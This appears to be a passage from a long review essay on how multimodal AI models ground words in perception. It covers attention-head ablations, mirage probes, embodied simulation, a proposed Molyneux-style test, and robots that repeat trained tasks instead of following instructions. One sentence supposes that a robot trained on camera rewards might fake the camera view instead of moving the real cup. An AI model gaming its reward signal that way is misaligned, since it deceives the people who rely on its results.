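| InternVL3-8B | 93.6% | 8.8% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 93.0% | 21.4% | 91.6% |

The models still wrote boxes in the correct format but put them in the wrong place. Performance on other tasks also fell. With the same 20 heads off, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on questions about object attributes dropped from 63.8% to 40.5%.

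Models built on the same language model depended on attention heads in the same positions, even when their vision encoders differed. When the heads at the positions that mattered in LLaVA-NeXT were switched off in Magma-8B, Magma-8B's score fell from 68.8% to zero. The positions may match because training on pictures adapts heads that were already useful for finding things in text.

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaced only the image information available to each head, and also found that heads in the middle and later layers mattered most.

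Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, point out that Park and colleagues compared their heads with a single random set, which could happen to be unusually harmless. Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 random sets, each with the same number of heads per layer as the set they were testing, and ran them on Qwen3-VL-8B. They blocked the heads' access to the image and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell on four-option questions about what a photograph shows. For the two best sets of 100 heads, the drop was about 0.12 larger than with an unrelated photograph. The random sets averaged close to zero and varied by less than 0.01, so one random set is unlikely to mislead in tests of this kind.

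The choice of random heads for comparison matters much more when researchers steer heads, forcing them to attend to a chosen part of the picture, than when they block them. With steering, scores for random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. The most necessary set scored 0.148, almost exactly the average of its random controls. Steering at this strength, the default in earlier work, therefore gives little evidence of whether the chosen heads are special, though a pilot with weaker steering looked more promising.

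Kadir and Sonntag also found that the way attention is measured affects which heads are selected. Rankings from two halves of the same data shared at least 96 of their top 100 heads, but rankings based on attention from different words in the sequence typically shared only 49. Blocking the 100 heads that attended most to the image had no measurable effect, so heavy attention to an image does not show that the model needs that attention.

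Park and colleagues' preferred way of choosing heads did poorly on questions about what a photograph shows, with an effect of only 0.01. It did much better when the picture was a grid of four images and the researchers hid either the relevant image or another one from the heads. Finding an object and naming it may therefore depend partly on different heads. If so, that would be a reason not to treat success at drawing boxes as a measure of whether words are grounded.

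The route from picture to word may also differ between models. In Wu and colleagues' small models, the heads carried information straight to the position where the model predicts the next word. In Qwen3-VL-8B, blocking the best heads at that position had no effect, while blocking them at the words of the question and answer options had the full effect. The model apparently combined the picture with those words before choosing its answer.

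These studies all trace where information comes from, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reveal what information the heads take from there. A head might carry an object's shape, its texture or only its position.

### Can internal states reveal a mirage?

Asadi and colleagues found that models often describe pictures they never received. *Mirage Probes* looks for signs that a model is doing something similar when the picture is there. The output cannot settle this, so as a proxy the paper labels a reply by what the model says when the picture is removed. The reply is a mirage if the model gives the same answer in similar words, and genuine if it says that it cannot answer. The label is imperfect, since a model that can answer without the picture may still use it when it is there.

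GPT-4o-mini reworded each question four times, so the topic stayed constant. Sometimes one wording led to a mirage and another to a genuine reply about the same picture. These pairs were used to fit a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the label, mirage or genuine, from the numbers inside the model.

On radiology questions, the probe was right 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 50% for guessing. A basic classifier that used only the words of the reply scored 62% and 59%. The probe therefore detected information that this classifier missed, but a better text classifier might have detected it too. Probes that used the difference between the model's internal states with and without the picture reached 97% and 96%. Because the labels also came from comparing those two conditions, these scores are less impressive than they seem.

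The researchers suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text prior, and in the other it builds a false picture internally and answers as if it had seen it. Part of their evidence is the Prior Harnessing Index, the logarithm of how many times more likely the correct answer becomes when the model receives the full question instead of just "What is the answer?" For Ovis2.5-2B, the index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the full question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely (if the logarithm is natural). On the radiology questions it averaged −0.41, so the full question made the correct answer less likely. The researchers infer that mirages about X-rays must come mostly from imagined pictures.

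The index cannot support this, because it considers only the correct answer. If the wording of a question made a wrong answer very likely, the model would produce a mirage from the text prior even though the index was low. The researchers call the two kinds a hypothesis and say their central claim "remains correlational". To test it, they would have to change the internal states that the probe picks out and see whether the mirages stop.

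### Does a word bring back the look of a thing?

Grounding in people may also work in the opposite direction, from words to perception. According to the theory of embodied simulation, we understand a sentence partly by reactivating the brain systems we would use to perceive or take part in what it describes. Much of the evidence comes from a task in which people read, for example, that someone hammered a nail into a wall, then see a picture of a nail and say whether it was mentioned in the sentence. They respond faster if the nail is horizontal, although the sentence doesn't specify its orientation.

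In *Multimodal Language Models Show Evidence of Embodied Simulation*, Jones and Trott (2024) adapted the task for CLIP and related models, measuring whether a model represented a sentence as more similar to a picture that fitted it than to one that didn't. A sentence about an egg in a skillet, for example, should be closer to a picture of a cracked egg than to one of an egg in its shell. Most of the models showed the effect for shape, the two largest showed it for colour, and none showed it for orientation.

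*Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) traced the failure with orientation to ImageBind's handling of text. The model could match a picture of a horizontal nail to the words "the nail was horizontal", but did not connect those words with hammering a nail into a wall. It showed no sensitivity to apparent size or loudness. GPT-2, which was trained only on text, did not connect any of the five implied features with its explicit description. That is weak evidence that pictures are needed, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the test only compared its internal representations of two sentences.

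In the data Jones and colleagues reanalysed, people were about 47 milliseconds slower when the picture did not fit, and a clear effect remained after the researchers accounted for the models' similarity scores. For shape, the best predictor of people's response times was ViLT, which processes words and pictures together throughout. It did better than CLIP, which processes them separately, even though ViLT was trained on about a hundredth as many image-text pairs. But BridgeTower, which also mixes the two, did worse than CLIP, so closer mixing alone does not explain ViLT's advantage.

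Jones and colleagues found that learning which pictures go with which captions is enough to produce some of the effect. They note that either the effect is poor evidence that people simulate scenes, or these models offer a simple account of how simulation works. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether simulation helps people understand a sentence or is just a by-product. Jones and Trott suggested damaging a model's representation of shape to see whether it then handled sentences about shape worse. This is the same kind of test as switching off heads, but it has the advantage of targeting a particular feature.

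### What would this evidence show about reference?

According to the historical theory, a word gets its reference from earlier speakers, so its reference does not depend on any of these attention heads. We call it a mistake when Qwen2.5-VL-7B draws its box around the wrong person after losing 20 heads because we assume the words still mean what they usually do.

The evidence is more useful to functional theories, which require a state to carry information and to have survived training for that reason. The aggregate heads meet the first requirement, at least for the notes or patches they draw on. There is also some evidence for the second, since the heads increased in number during training and removing them raised surprisal, the quantity that training lowers. A better test of why training kept these heads would be to block this route throughout training and see whether the gain still appeared,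 and if so, by what other route.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a theory of content for neural networks should identify which states represent things, predict what happens when we intervene on those states, separate content from mere correlation, and explain how error is possible. Experiments with attention heads help mainly with the first two. If a head carried information from a dark cow to the word "horse", and the caption also said "horse", switching the head off would still raise the word's surprisal, so the head would pass the test. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states may not correspond to human concepts at all, so a head might track a mixture of shape and texture for which English has no word.

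Park and colleagues' results might give some support to theories that base reference on perceptual contact, since the heads select one object from among several, as attention does in Campbell's theory. But the models found each object from a phrase that described it, so they could succeed by locating whatever fitted the description. The video test with two identical cubes would provide more direct evidence about these theories.

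## How could Molyneux's test be run on a model?

Switching off attention heads can show how a model uses an image to produce a word. But the models in those experiments had already been trained on images paired with text, whereas the man in Molyneux's question had never learned to match words to what he saw.

A released multimodal model cannot stand in for Molyneux's man blind from birth, because its training has already paired shape words with pictures. It is more like M.M., who could see until the age of three. A tester could try to make the model unlearn those pairings, but would then have to prove that no trace of them remained.

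The alternative is to build an artificial network to serve as the subject. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) points out that researchers can observe and change anything inside such a network, so they can run experiments that would be impossible on a living subject. They can choose every picture the network receives and save a copy of the network just before the first test. The closest existing experiments each withhold only some of the evidence that Molyneux's man lacked.

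### Learning the look of a thing from a description

Barbano, Molinaro and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Modalities with Natural Language Supervision*, pose what they call a "slightly revisited" version of Molyneux's riddle, for a model that already has some visual knowledge. They picked objects that CLIP often fails to name, such as a moongate, which is a circular opening in a garden wall, and a tonometer, which measures pressure inside the eye. They taught CLIP each name without using a photograph of the object:

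1. They took a written description that left out the name, such as one of a perfectly circular stone archway set into a larger wall.
2. Starting from random noise, they adjusted an image over 5,000 steps until CLIP rated it as similar to the description. They made ten such images for each object.
3. They added the name to the description and trained CLIP's image encoder to match the ten images to it.

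They then tested CLIP on real photographs. The table shows the results for one training setting. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 other categories, to show how much the model forgot.

| Model and object | Correct before | Correct after | ImageNet, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller CLIP, moongate | 0% | 60% | 58.1%, 56.4% |
| Smaller CLIP, tonometer | 50% | 80% | 58.1%, 55.6% |
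| Larger CLIP, moongate | 79% | 100% | 70.8%, 70.5% |
| Larger CLIP, tonometer | 32% | 79% | 70.8%, 70.6% |

There were only ten photographs per object for the smaller model and, judging by the percentages, 19 for the larger one. The larger model recognised most moongates before the experiment, so its training data probably included some. A third model, ViLT, never learned to recognise them.

CLIP already had visual features for words like "circular", "stone" and "wall", so the description only had to combine them. Someone who recognises a zebra from Harnad's "horse with stripes" also combines features they already know. The method worked much less well when the features were missing. When Barbano and colleagues described five chest X-ray findings to the larger CLIP, its accuracy rose from 22.4% to 25.9%, where chance is 20%. Its accuracy stayed at zero on the two findings it had never identified,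 and fell from 59.5% to 4% on a third. Molyneux's man has even less to combine, because he hasn't linked any word he knows to anything he has seen.

A tester could make the description more like touch by listing the distances and turns a finger would follow around an invented outline. A released model would then be asked to pick the outline from two pictures. The test would be cheap to run, and the outline could not have appeared in the model's training data. But that training has already paired phrases like "left turn" and "right angle" with pictures, so a pass would again show only that the model can combine what it learned from pictures.

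### Withholding the word "bird"

Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) controlled more of the evidence in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*. They connected DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, to language models trained only on text. They froze both and trained only the projector between them, using yes-or-no questions about photographs, such as "Is there a koala in this image?" The photographs covered 1,216 specific categories, like "crow" and "parrot", which belong to 53 broader ones, like "bird" and "vehicle".

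In the strictest version, the projector's training included none of the 53 broader words. The model learned to answer questions about crows and parrots, and then had to say whether a new photograph contained a bird. It did well when its language model had trained on text, but scored close to chance when the language model's parameters were still random.

What Xu and colleagues withheld was any pairing of the word "bird" with a picture. They did not withhold the names of individual birds, and the language model had learned from text that a crow is a bird. It might therefore have named the crow internally and applied the rule. To test this, they trained more models on wrong names. These are the results for the largest language model, with 8 billion parameters:

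| Names in training | Example | Score on the withheld words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Crows called "crow" | 78.4 |
| Swapped within a broader category | Penguins called "crow" | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across categories | Kayaks called "crow" | 50.0 |

The score, macro F1, averages performance on "yes" questions and "no" questions, grouped by their correct answer. Always giving the more common answer would score 39.2, and tossing a coin would score just under 50.

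The model had learned to call kayaks "crows", but it did not report birds in pictures of kayaks, as it would have if it had simply applied the rule that crows are birds. Xu and colleagues conclude that the generalisation requires both knowledge from text and category members that look alike. Across the 53 broader words, scores were higher when a category's pictures looked more alike, but the language model's knowledge of the category, as tested in a text-only quiz, made no measurable difference.

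A smaller experiment tested whether it matters which group of look-alikes gets which names. The researchers swapped the names of whole categories, so that school supplies, for example, received the names of birds. The model scored 51.5 with the swapped names and 57.5 with the correct ones, and the difference was not significant. The correct answers were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", so guessing would have scored about 50. The result is therefore at best weak evidence that "bird" attaches to any group of similar things with birds' names.

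In Molyneux's test, a model could still work out how to use a withheld word from the rest of its training data. Removing "cube" from the captions but leaving in "dice" would repeat the experiment with crows and birds, because the model could use what it learned about dice to work out how to use "cube".

Xu and colleagues also tried to teach models "below" from pictures and test them on "above". The models failed to learn "below", so the experiment could not test whether that learning transferred to "above". Researchers need to check that a model has learned what it was taught before they interpret the result of a transfer experiment.

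### Robots that touch and see

Robots can come closer to Molyneux's two senses, sight and touch. Falco, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Cross-modal Object Recognition*, gave a robot 40 visual examples of each of 15 objects, then had it identify them by touch without having touched any of them before. It was right 94.7% of the time, which would be 71 of 75 attempts if each of the five touch examples per object counted once. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

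This is Molyneux's test in reverse, and the robot seems to pass it easily, partly because the engineers had turned both sight and touch into lists of points in space before it learned anything. The camera measured depth, so it produced a set of points on the object's surface. From touch, the engineers kept only the points of contact and discarded anything else such sensors can measure, such as force and friction. They then filled the gaps in both sets of points and thinned them to one point per 5 mm cube.

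The experiment partly supports Leibniz, because it shows that the geometry sight and touch share is enough to identify an object once something has put that geometry into a common form. Molyneux's test should determine whether a learner could find that form without an engineer's help.

In *Learning to Identify Object Instances by Touch*, Lin, Calandra and Levine (2019) trained a network to judge whether a touch reading and a photograph came from the same object. A robot collected the data by grasping 98 objects while a camera photographed them. The network learned the link between touch and sight itself, without learning any object names. On 18 objects kept out of training, it was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is modest, but the network beat human volunteers at picking the touched object from several photographs.

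Lin and colleagues cite Molyneux, but they trained their network on touch and sight together, which his question rules out. The network's sense of touch was also unusually like sight. Each sensor was a camera behind a soft gel, filming the dents an object made. The touch and vision branches both started from a network trained to classify photographs. *Connecting Touch and Vision via Cross-Modal Prediction* (2019) also uses paired readings, to predict what a robot would see from what it feels and vice versa. *This AI Knows What It’s Touching* (Yu, Lin and Xiao, 2025) adds language to the two senses, which makes a test with names possible in principle.

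### Can models match shapes by sight alone?

Like Held's patients, a model must first show that it can match shapes by sight alone, and it may well fail. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) criticizes existing tests for not separating a grasp of geometry from shortcuts based on texture and context.

*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) does separate them. Each question shows an object in one panel and asks which of three others contains an object of the same shape. Guessing would earn 33%. The researchers could change the object's surface, its orientation and its background independently. These are the scores for computer-generated solid objects:

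| Matcher | Only the surface changed | Only the orientation changed | Surface, orientation and background changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 98% | 93% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 92% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 82% | 69% |
| Network trained only to match shapes | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| People | 98% | 98% | 97% |

Changing only the surface barely lowered most of these models' scores, so they were not just matching textures. Changing everything at once lowered their scores much more than it lowered people's. The specialised network's near-perfect scores show that the pictures contain enough information. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

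The models had as much trouble with flat, abstract outlines as with solid objects, though the flat task is simpler. They did better on outlines that resembled something with a name, while people did almost perfectly on both kinds. In another condition, one model described each shape separately, and a second model chose the match from the descriptions alone. It did about as well as models that received the pictures. The researchers infer that a model's internal representation of a shape contains little more than its verbal description. Similar scores do not establish this, because the two methods might fail on different shapes. Even so, a tester should use shapes that are hard to describe, so that a model cannot match touch to sight using a phrase like "long with a hook at one end".

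*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports a similar weakness on tests that doctors use on patients with brain damage. Psychologists at the University of Auckland gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 of these tests, with 1,586 pictures. Most of the pictures could not have been in the models' training data. The three models scored slightly higher than people at recognising objects, but on 16 to 18 of the tests they scored more than two standard deviations below the human average, the usual threshold for a clinical deficit. All three did worse than chance at matching partly hidden shapes.

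According to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*, the models could recognise a banana from its outline but struggled to pick which of two blobs matched a third. Katherine Storrs, the senior author, suggests that training captions name many objects but seldom describe the exact size, shape and position of lines. If she is right, a model's ability to name cubes is poor evidence that it could pass the visual control with an unfamiliar shape.

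The choice of vision encoder therefore matters. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* scored 86 image models on pairs of pictures that arrange the same local textures into different objects. DINOv2 was among the best, and it suits this test because it has never trained on captions. It is still not ideal, because in the matching test with everything changed, comparing its outputs directly gave 73%, while a small network trained to extract the shape information from them reached 83%.

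Shading in the pictures may help a model recognize shapes. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* found that people were far better than every network tested at classifying objects by shape when the surface was misleading, but that the gap was smaller when the pictures included shading and other depth cues. Texture is a less reliable aid, since Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) report in *Anchored, Not Graded* that vision-language models fail to judge a surface's slant from it.

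### Building the newly sighted model

A tester could start with a language model trained on text, an image encoder like DINOv2 and a touch encoder with random parameters. The touch readings come from a simulated hand that closes on an object from many directions, recording its joint angles and the pressure on each fingertip. These readings are lists of numbers and, unlike the images from the gel sensors, don't resemble photographs.

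The touch encoder trains on 200 invented shapes, each with an invented name and in several sizes and materials. The vision side trains on pictures of 200 other shapes, with captions about colour, surface and number. Without captions, the language model couldn't interpret the visual tokens, and a failure would show only that the tokens had never been connected to the language model. The captions contain no shape words and, for the reason the crows illustrate, no names of objects. No training example pairs the look of an object with its feel.

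Position words such as "left" and "above" need separate treatment, because a model that learned them through both senses would already have part of the shared space that Evans's philosopher V relied on. The tester could train one version with position words in both sets of captions and another without them in the visual set.

The language model's training text includes the fact that a cube has eight corners, but Molyneux's man could have known that too. The test uses new shapes with new names, so such facts are little help.

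### Running the test

In each trial, the model receives a sample object with a new shape and a new word for that shape. It then receives two more objects and has to pick the one the word applies to. The model receives all three objects through touch in the touch-to-touch condition, and through vision in the vision-to-vision condition. In the touch-to-vision condition, it receives the sample through touch and the two options through vision. If the model fails the vision-to-vision condition, the tester can train it to match pictures by shape, without names, and try again.

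The seen objects appear from a new angle and in a new colour each time, so that neither outline nor colour reveals the answer. Texture needs more care because it can also be felt. In half the trials, the right option has the same roughness as the sample, and in the other half the wrong option does.

| The model chooses by | Texture favours the right option | Texture favours the wrong option | Overall |
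| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Texture | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Shape in 40% of trials, texture in the rest | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The third model would seem from its overall score to transfer shape well, even though it mostly matched roughness. The tester should also include wrong options with the same number of corners as the right one, to catch a model that identifies shapes by reasoning about their corners, as Leibniz's man would.

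Names can also leak information. A language model was probably trained on text about Bouba and Kiki, and might match a word that sounds like "kiki" to a spiky shape. The tester can run each trial twice from the same saved copy of the model, swapping the two shapes' names the second time. A model that relies on touch will switch its choice. The tester should also train a separate model with the touch names scrambled, so that the same name goes with a different shape each time. This model cannot learn what the names mean, so if it still does well on touch-to-vision trials, something else is giving away the answers, such as sharper pictures of the right option.

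With 400 trials, a model that guessed would average 200 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. A model needs 221 correct answers, or about 55%, to be significantly better than guessing at the 5% level on a two-tailed test. A model that recognised the shape in 20% of trials and guessed in the rest would have a true accuracy of 60% and score at least 221 about 98% of the time.

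A failure would also be more informative than it was with Held's patients. Unlike a patient, the model can start every trial from the saved copy, as if it had never been tested. If it got exactly 200 of 400 trials right, the 95% confidence interval would run from 45% to 55%, so the tester could conclude that recognition occurred in no more than about 10% of trials.

These figures assume 400 independent trials, so the tester needs 400 different pairs of shapes, not ten pairs shown 40 times each. One trained model is also only one subject. If the tester trained ten models from different random starting points and none had any transfer, all ten would score above 50% only about once in 1,000 experiments.

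Finally, the tester needs a model of the same design that is trained on the look and feel of the same objects together. If this model can't match felt shapes to seen ones either, the tester can't use the newly sighted model's failure to judge whether shared experience is necessary.

| Touch-to-touch | Vision-to-vision | Touch-to-vision | What it would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails | Passes | Fails | The model cannot learn a name for what it feels |
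| Passes | Fails | Fails | Its sight is too poor for a fair test, as with Cheselden's patient |
| Passes | Passes | Fails, as does the model with paired training | The design cannot carry shape between the senses, or needs more training |
| Passes | Passes | Fails, but the model with paired training passes | For this design, experience of each sense separately is not enough, as Molyneux and Locke would expect |
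| Passes | Passes | Passes only when texture agrees | It matches roughness, not shape |
| Passes | Passes | Passes unless both options have the same number of corners | It compares single features |
| Passes | Passes | Passes only if the captions included position words | Shared words for space help to supply the link |
| Passes | Passes | Passes with every kind of wrong option | Shape transfers without any joint experience |
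| Fails (scrambled names) | Passes | Passes | The test leaks the answer |

In the fourth case, the tester could then give some copies of the model paired practice and others separate practice, which nobody could do with newly sighted children.

### Does a shared encoder build in the answer?

One might object that the designer decides the result. If a single encoder handles both senses, or an engineer converts both into points in space, a pass only reflects what the designer built in. Separate encoders do not fully avoid this problem, because both feed the same language model.

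But a model whose senses share parts is not guaranteed to pass the test. Falco and colleagues gave both senses the same format and still found that evening out the two sets of points was key to the robot's performance. The same encoder can process a picture and a list of joint angles and give unrelated outputs for the same shape.

The better response is to vary what the two senses share. One version would convert both senses to points in space, another would share an encoder, and a third would share only the language model. The tester could also replace that language model with one whose parameters start out random, as Xu and colleagues did, to test whether knowledge from text helps. If only the first version passed, the right comparison would be with Evans's philosopher B, who can explain a newly sighted man's success by an inborn link between two separate concepts. The tester would then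 know how much has to be built in, and not only that a model can pass.

A model would probably fail the version in which touch and vision share the least. Training rewards the touch side for representing felt shapes in a way that lets the language model name them, and the vision side for doing the same with colours. Nothing rewards the vision side for representing a seen shape similarly to the matching felt one. As the cube and sphere example showed, similarity alone could not determine which of two objects is which, though the pattern of similarities among many shapes might help. A clear pass would therefore be surprising, and would be good evidence that separate experience of two senses can lead to compatible representations of shape.

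### Would a pass show that the word refers?

Passing the test would show that the model represents felt and seen shapes compatibly. Mickus, Zosa and Paperno (2023), in *Grounded and Well-rounded*, would count this as a weak kind of grounding, in which one function maps different inputs into a common space and a second does the task. A translation program that maps French and Chinese into a common space has the same structure, but that alone would not prove that its words refer to anything.

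Strong grounding, as Mickus and colleagues define it, requires that training on another input changes how the model handles language itself. They trained models to write English captions from videos, from Chinese captions or from other English captions, and compared groups of 40 models with matched accuracy. Among models that each used one kind of input, two of the same kind agreed more than two of different kinds in 88% of comparisons. For models trained on several kinds of input but given only English in the test, the figure was 52%, where 50% would mean no difference. They take this as evidence for strong grounding, but the effect is very small.

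A pass would still help settle whether a model's internal state represents a cube or only a pattern of pixels, because a state that also responds to a cube in the hand probably doesn't represent only pixels. Spence and Di Stefano, in *Old and new versions of the Molyneux question*, note that touch and vision are usually thought to have the physical stimulus in common in shape matching. The simplest explanation of a state that responds to both would then be that it tracks the object's shape. On a functional theory of representation, the tester would also have to show that training kept the state because it tracked shape. In this experiment, only touch training could have done so for the names.

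The historical theory is easier to apply to invented words, because the tester knows their whole history. Someone named a shape "wug" in front of the model, much as in Kripke's baptism, and no earlier speaker had used the word. The model could then fail every touch-to-vision trial and still have a word for the shape, just as Cheselden's patient had words for things he could not recognise by sight. But the simulation contained no physical object to name, only a file of coordinates from which the software computed both how the shape felt and how it looked. For "that wug" to refer to a particular thing, the model would need a physical hand and a physical wug to touch with it.

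## Why does grounding matter when a model is told to act in the world?

Some multimodal models now control robot arms. If someone tells such a robot, "Put the cup by the sink," it might pick up the wrong cup, or do whatever it usually does in that kitchen regardless of the instruction. If its training rewarded what a camera showed, it might make the camera show a cup by the sink while the real cup is somewhere else.

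### Which cup does the speaker mean?

Suppose two cups are on the table, one blue and one turquoise, and someone asks for "the blue one". "Blue" might fit both, but a listener can reason that a speaker who meant the turquoise cup would have said "turquoise". Linguists study this skill with reference games, in which one player describes one of several objects and another tries to pick it out.

In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners*, Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave models conversations from two sets of games that people had played. In one set, the players chose among three patches of colour. In the other, each of the three options was a three-by-three grid of coloured squares. The model received the options side by side in one image and had to answer "left", "middle" or "right", so guessing would be right a third of the time.

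| Player | Patches | Patches with similar colours | Grids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 90.0% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion parameters) | 87.5% | 80.3% | 66.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (34 billion) | 80.3% | 70.2% | 37.9% |
| Janus-Pro (7 billion) | 68.4% | 56.8% | 39.5% |

The best model did almost as well on patches as people, who were sometimes wrong. It scored the same on grids as a player who recognises the right grid half the time and guesses otherwise.

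Position words seem to cause many of the errors on grids. One speaker described a grid as having a bright purplish blue square at the bottom right. That grid was on the left, but all eight models whose answers the paper lists chose the one on the right. Across the games, every model tended to repeat whichever position word the players had used. A robot with this habit might take the cup on the right when asked for the cup with a chip on its right side. A tester could check for the habit by rearranging the grids and keeping the description the same, since a model that repeats "right" will not change its answer.

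Junker and colleagues tested only models they could run themselves, and newer ones may do better. The models were also at a disadvantage because the human players could ask questions, while the models only received the finished conversation. A robot in a kitchen could ask "Which cup?", and asking is often better than guessing well.

After choosing the right cup in a picture, a robot also needs to keep track of that cup, because someone may move the cups while the robot is reaching. Perceptual theories of reference would require this tracking too.

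### Doing the usual thing

Now suppose there is only one cup, and in every training example from this kitchen the robot had to put it by the sink. Someone asks the robot to put the cup on the shelf, and it puts the cup by the sink.

A model can also rely on the image and ignore the words, the reverse of relying on a text prior. If each training scene comes with only one task, a robot that recognises a kitchen may not need the instruction to choose the task. A tester can check for this by rewording the instruction, removing it or asking for a different task in the same scene.

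| Instruction | A robot that follows the words | A robot that repeats the usual task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Put the cup by the sink" | Sink | Sink |
| "Set the mug down next to the basin" | Sink | Sink |
| None | Waits or asks | Sink |
| "Put the cup on the shelf" | Shelf | Sink |

Rewording the instruction doesn't distinguish the two robots. Removing it shows whether a robot needs it, but a robot that can manage without an instruction may still follow one. The best test is the one in the last row.

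Researchers have run all three tests on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Most of the tests use LIBERO, which has four suites of ten simulated household tasks. Models often score above 90% on the standard LIBERO test, but *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that it repeats the training tasks with barely visible changes in where the objects start.

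Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran three well-known models on LIBERO with and without the instruction:

| Model | With instruction, average | Without: Spatial | Without: Object | Without: Goal | Without: Long | Without, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |
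| π0.5 | 96.9% | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% |

The Goal suite is the exception because all ten of its tasks take place in the same scene. Without the instruction, two of the three models scored almost exactly 10%, the success rate expected of a robot that does one of the ten tasks without knowing which is wanted. With the instruction, all three scored over 95%. They had therefore learned to use the words where the training scene did not reveal the task.

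*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar pattern after replacing every instruction with a phrase like "do something". A version of π0 with an added steering method still succeeded 62.5% of the time on average, but only 5.4% on the Goal suite. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, also found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite without an instruction as with one. But they report a large drop only on the Long suite, where Fang and colleagues measured 85%. Neither paper explains the difference.

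In one case that Zhou and colleagues describe, a robot told to put the salad dressing in the basket picked up a can of alphabet soup that the researchers had put in the dressing's place. When they left the spot empty, the robot grasped at the air. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd".

These robots do depend on their cameras. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera image, success fell almost to zero. But the robots may be responding to the scene as a whole, or to where an object usually is, rather than to the object itself. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position in the simulator, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4.

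### Contradicting the usual task

When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, the success rate fell nearly to zero. One robot was told to pick up the butter but picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training.

Fang and colleagues built a larger test of this kind, with 50 new tasks in LIBERO scenes. They recorded whether the robot completed the new task, whether it at least touched the right object, and whether it did the old task instead.

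| Model | Completed the new task | Touched the right object | Did the old task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 4.7% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 28.8% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 30.8% | 60.9% |

The new tasks might have been too hard. To check, the researchers took 15 of them and removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up in that scene. Average success rose from 20% to 40%, so the robots could do some tasks that they had failed while the old object was there. Removing an object also makes a scene less cluttered, so a better control would have removed a different object in other trials. Most attempts still failed, so habit was not the only problem.

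Fang and colleagues also tried to make the instruction count for more. At each step, they calculated the movement the robot would make with the instruction and the one it would make without it, then exaggerated the difference:

movement = without + ω × (with − without)

Suppose the hand would move 10 cm left without the instruction and 4 cm left with it. The instruction shifts the movement 6 cm to the right. With ω = 2, the shift doubles to 12 cm, and the hand moves 2 cm to the right.

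The better version of the method raised π0.5's success rate on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut how often the model did the old task instead from 60.9% to 36.2%. The drop in wrong actions was larger than the gain in correct ones. The method can only amplify an effect the words already have, so it would not help a robot that moved identically with and without the instruction.

### Do later models follow instructions better?

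Models published in October 2026 score higher on LIBERO-Plus, which tests seven kinds of change, including reworded instructions. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 91.2% on reworded instructions. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) reached 80.0% overall and 83.9% on reworded instructions without extra training on the altered tasks. The paper cautions that this does not show that the model understands all variations in language.

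The caution is justified, because a rewording leaves the task the same. LIBERO-Plus has 1,537 tasks with reworded instructions, 410 of them from the Goal suite. A robot that ignored every instruction, but did the other 1,127 tasks perfectly and a tenth of the Goal tasks by luck, would score

(1,127 + 41) / 1,537 ≈ 76%

Both newer models beat this figure, so they probably understand at least some rewordings. But OpenVLA-OFT also beat it slightly, with 79.5%, and still completed almost none of Fang and colleagues' new tasks. π0.5 was the strongest competitor in ΔWAM's comparison, 2.1 points behind overall, but the version Fang and colleagues tested completed only 13.2% of the new tasks. A model could therefore score well on LIBERO-Plus and still repeat the usual task when someone asks for a new one.

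LIBERO-PRO is more useful here because it scores reworded instructions and changed tasks separately. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes using 200 attempts for each suite and type of change. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about ±7 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a robot that mostly does the old task.

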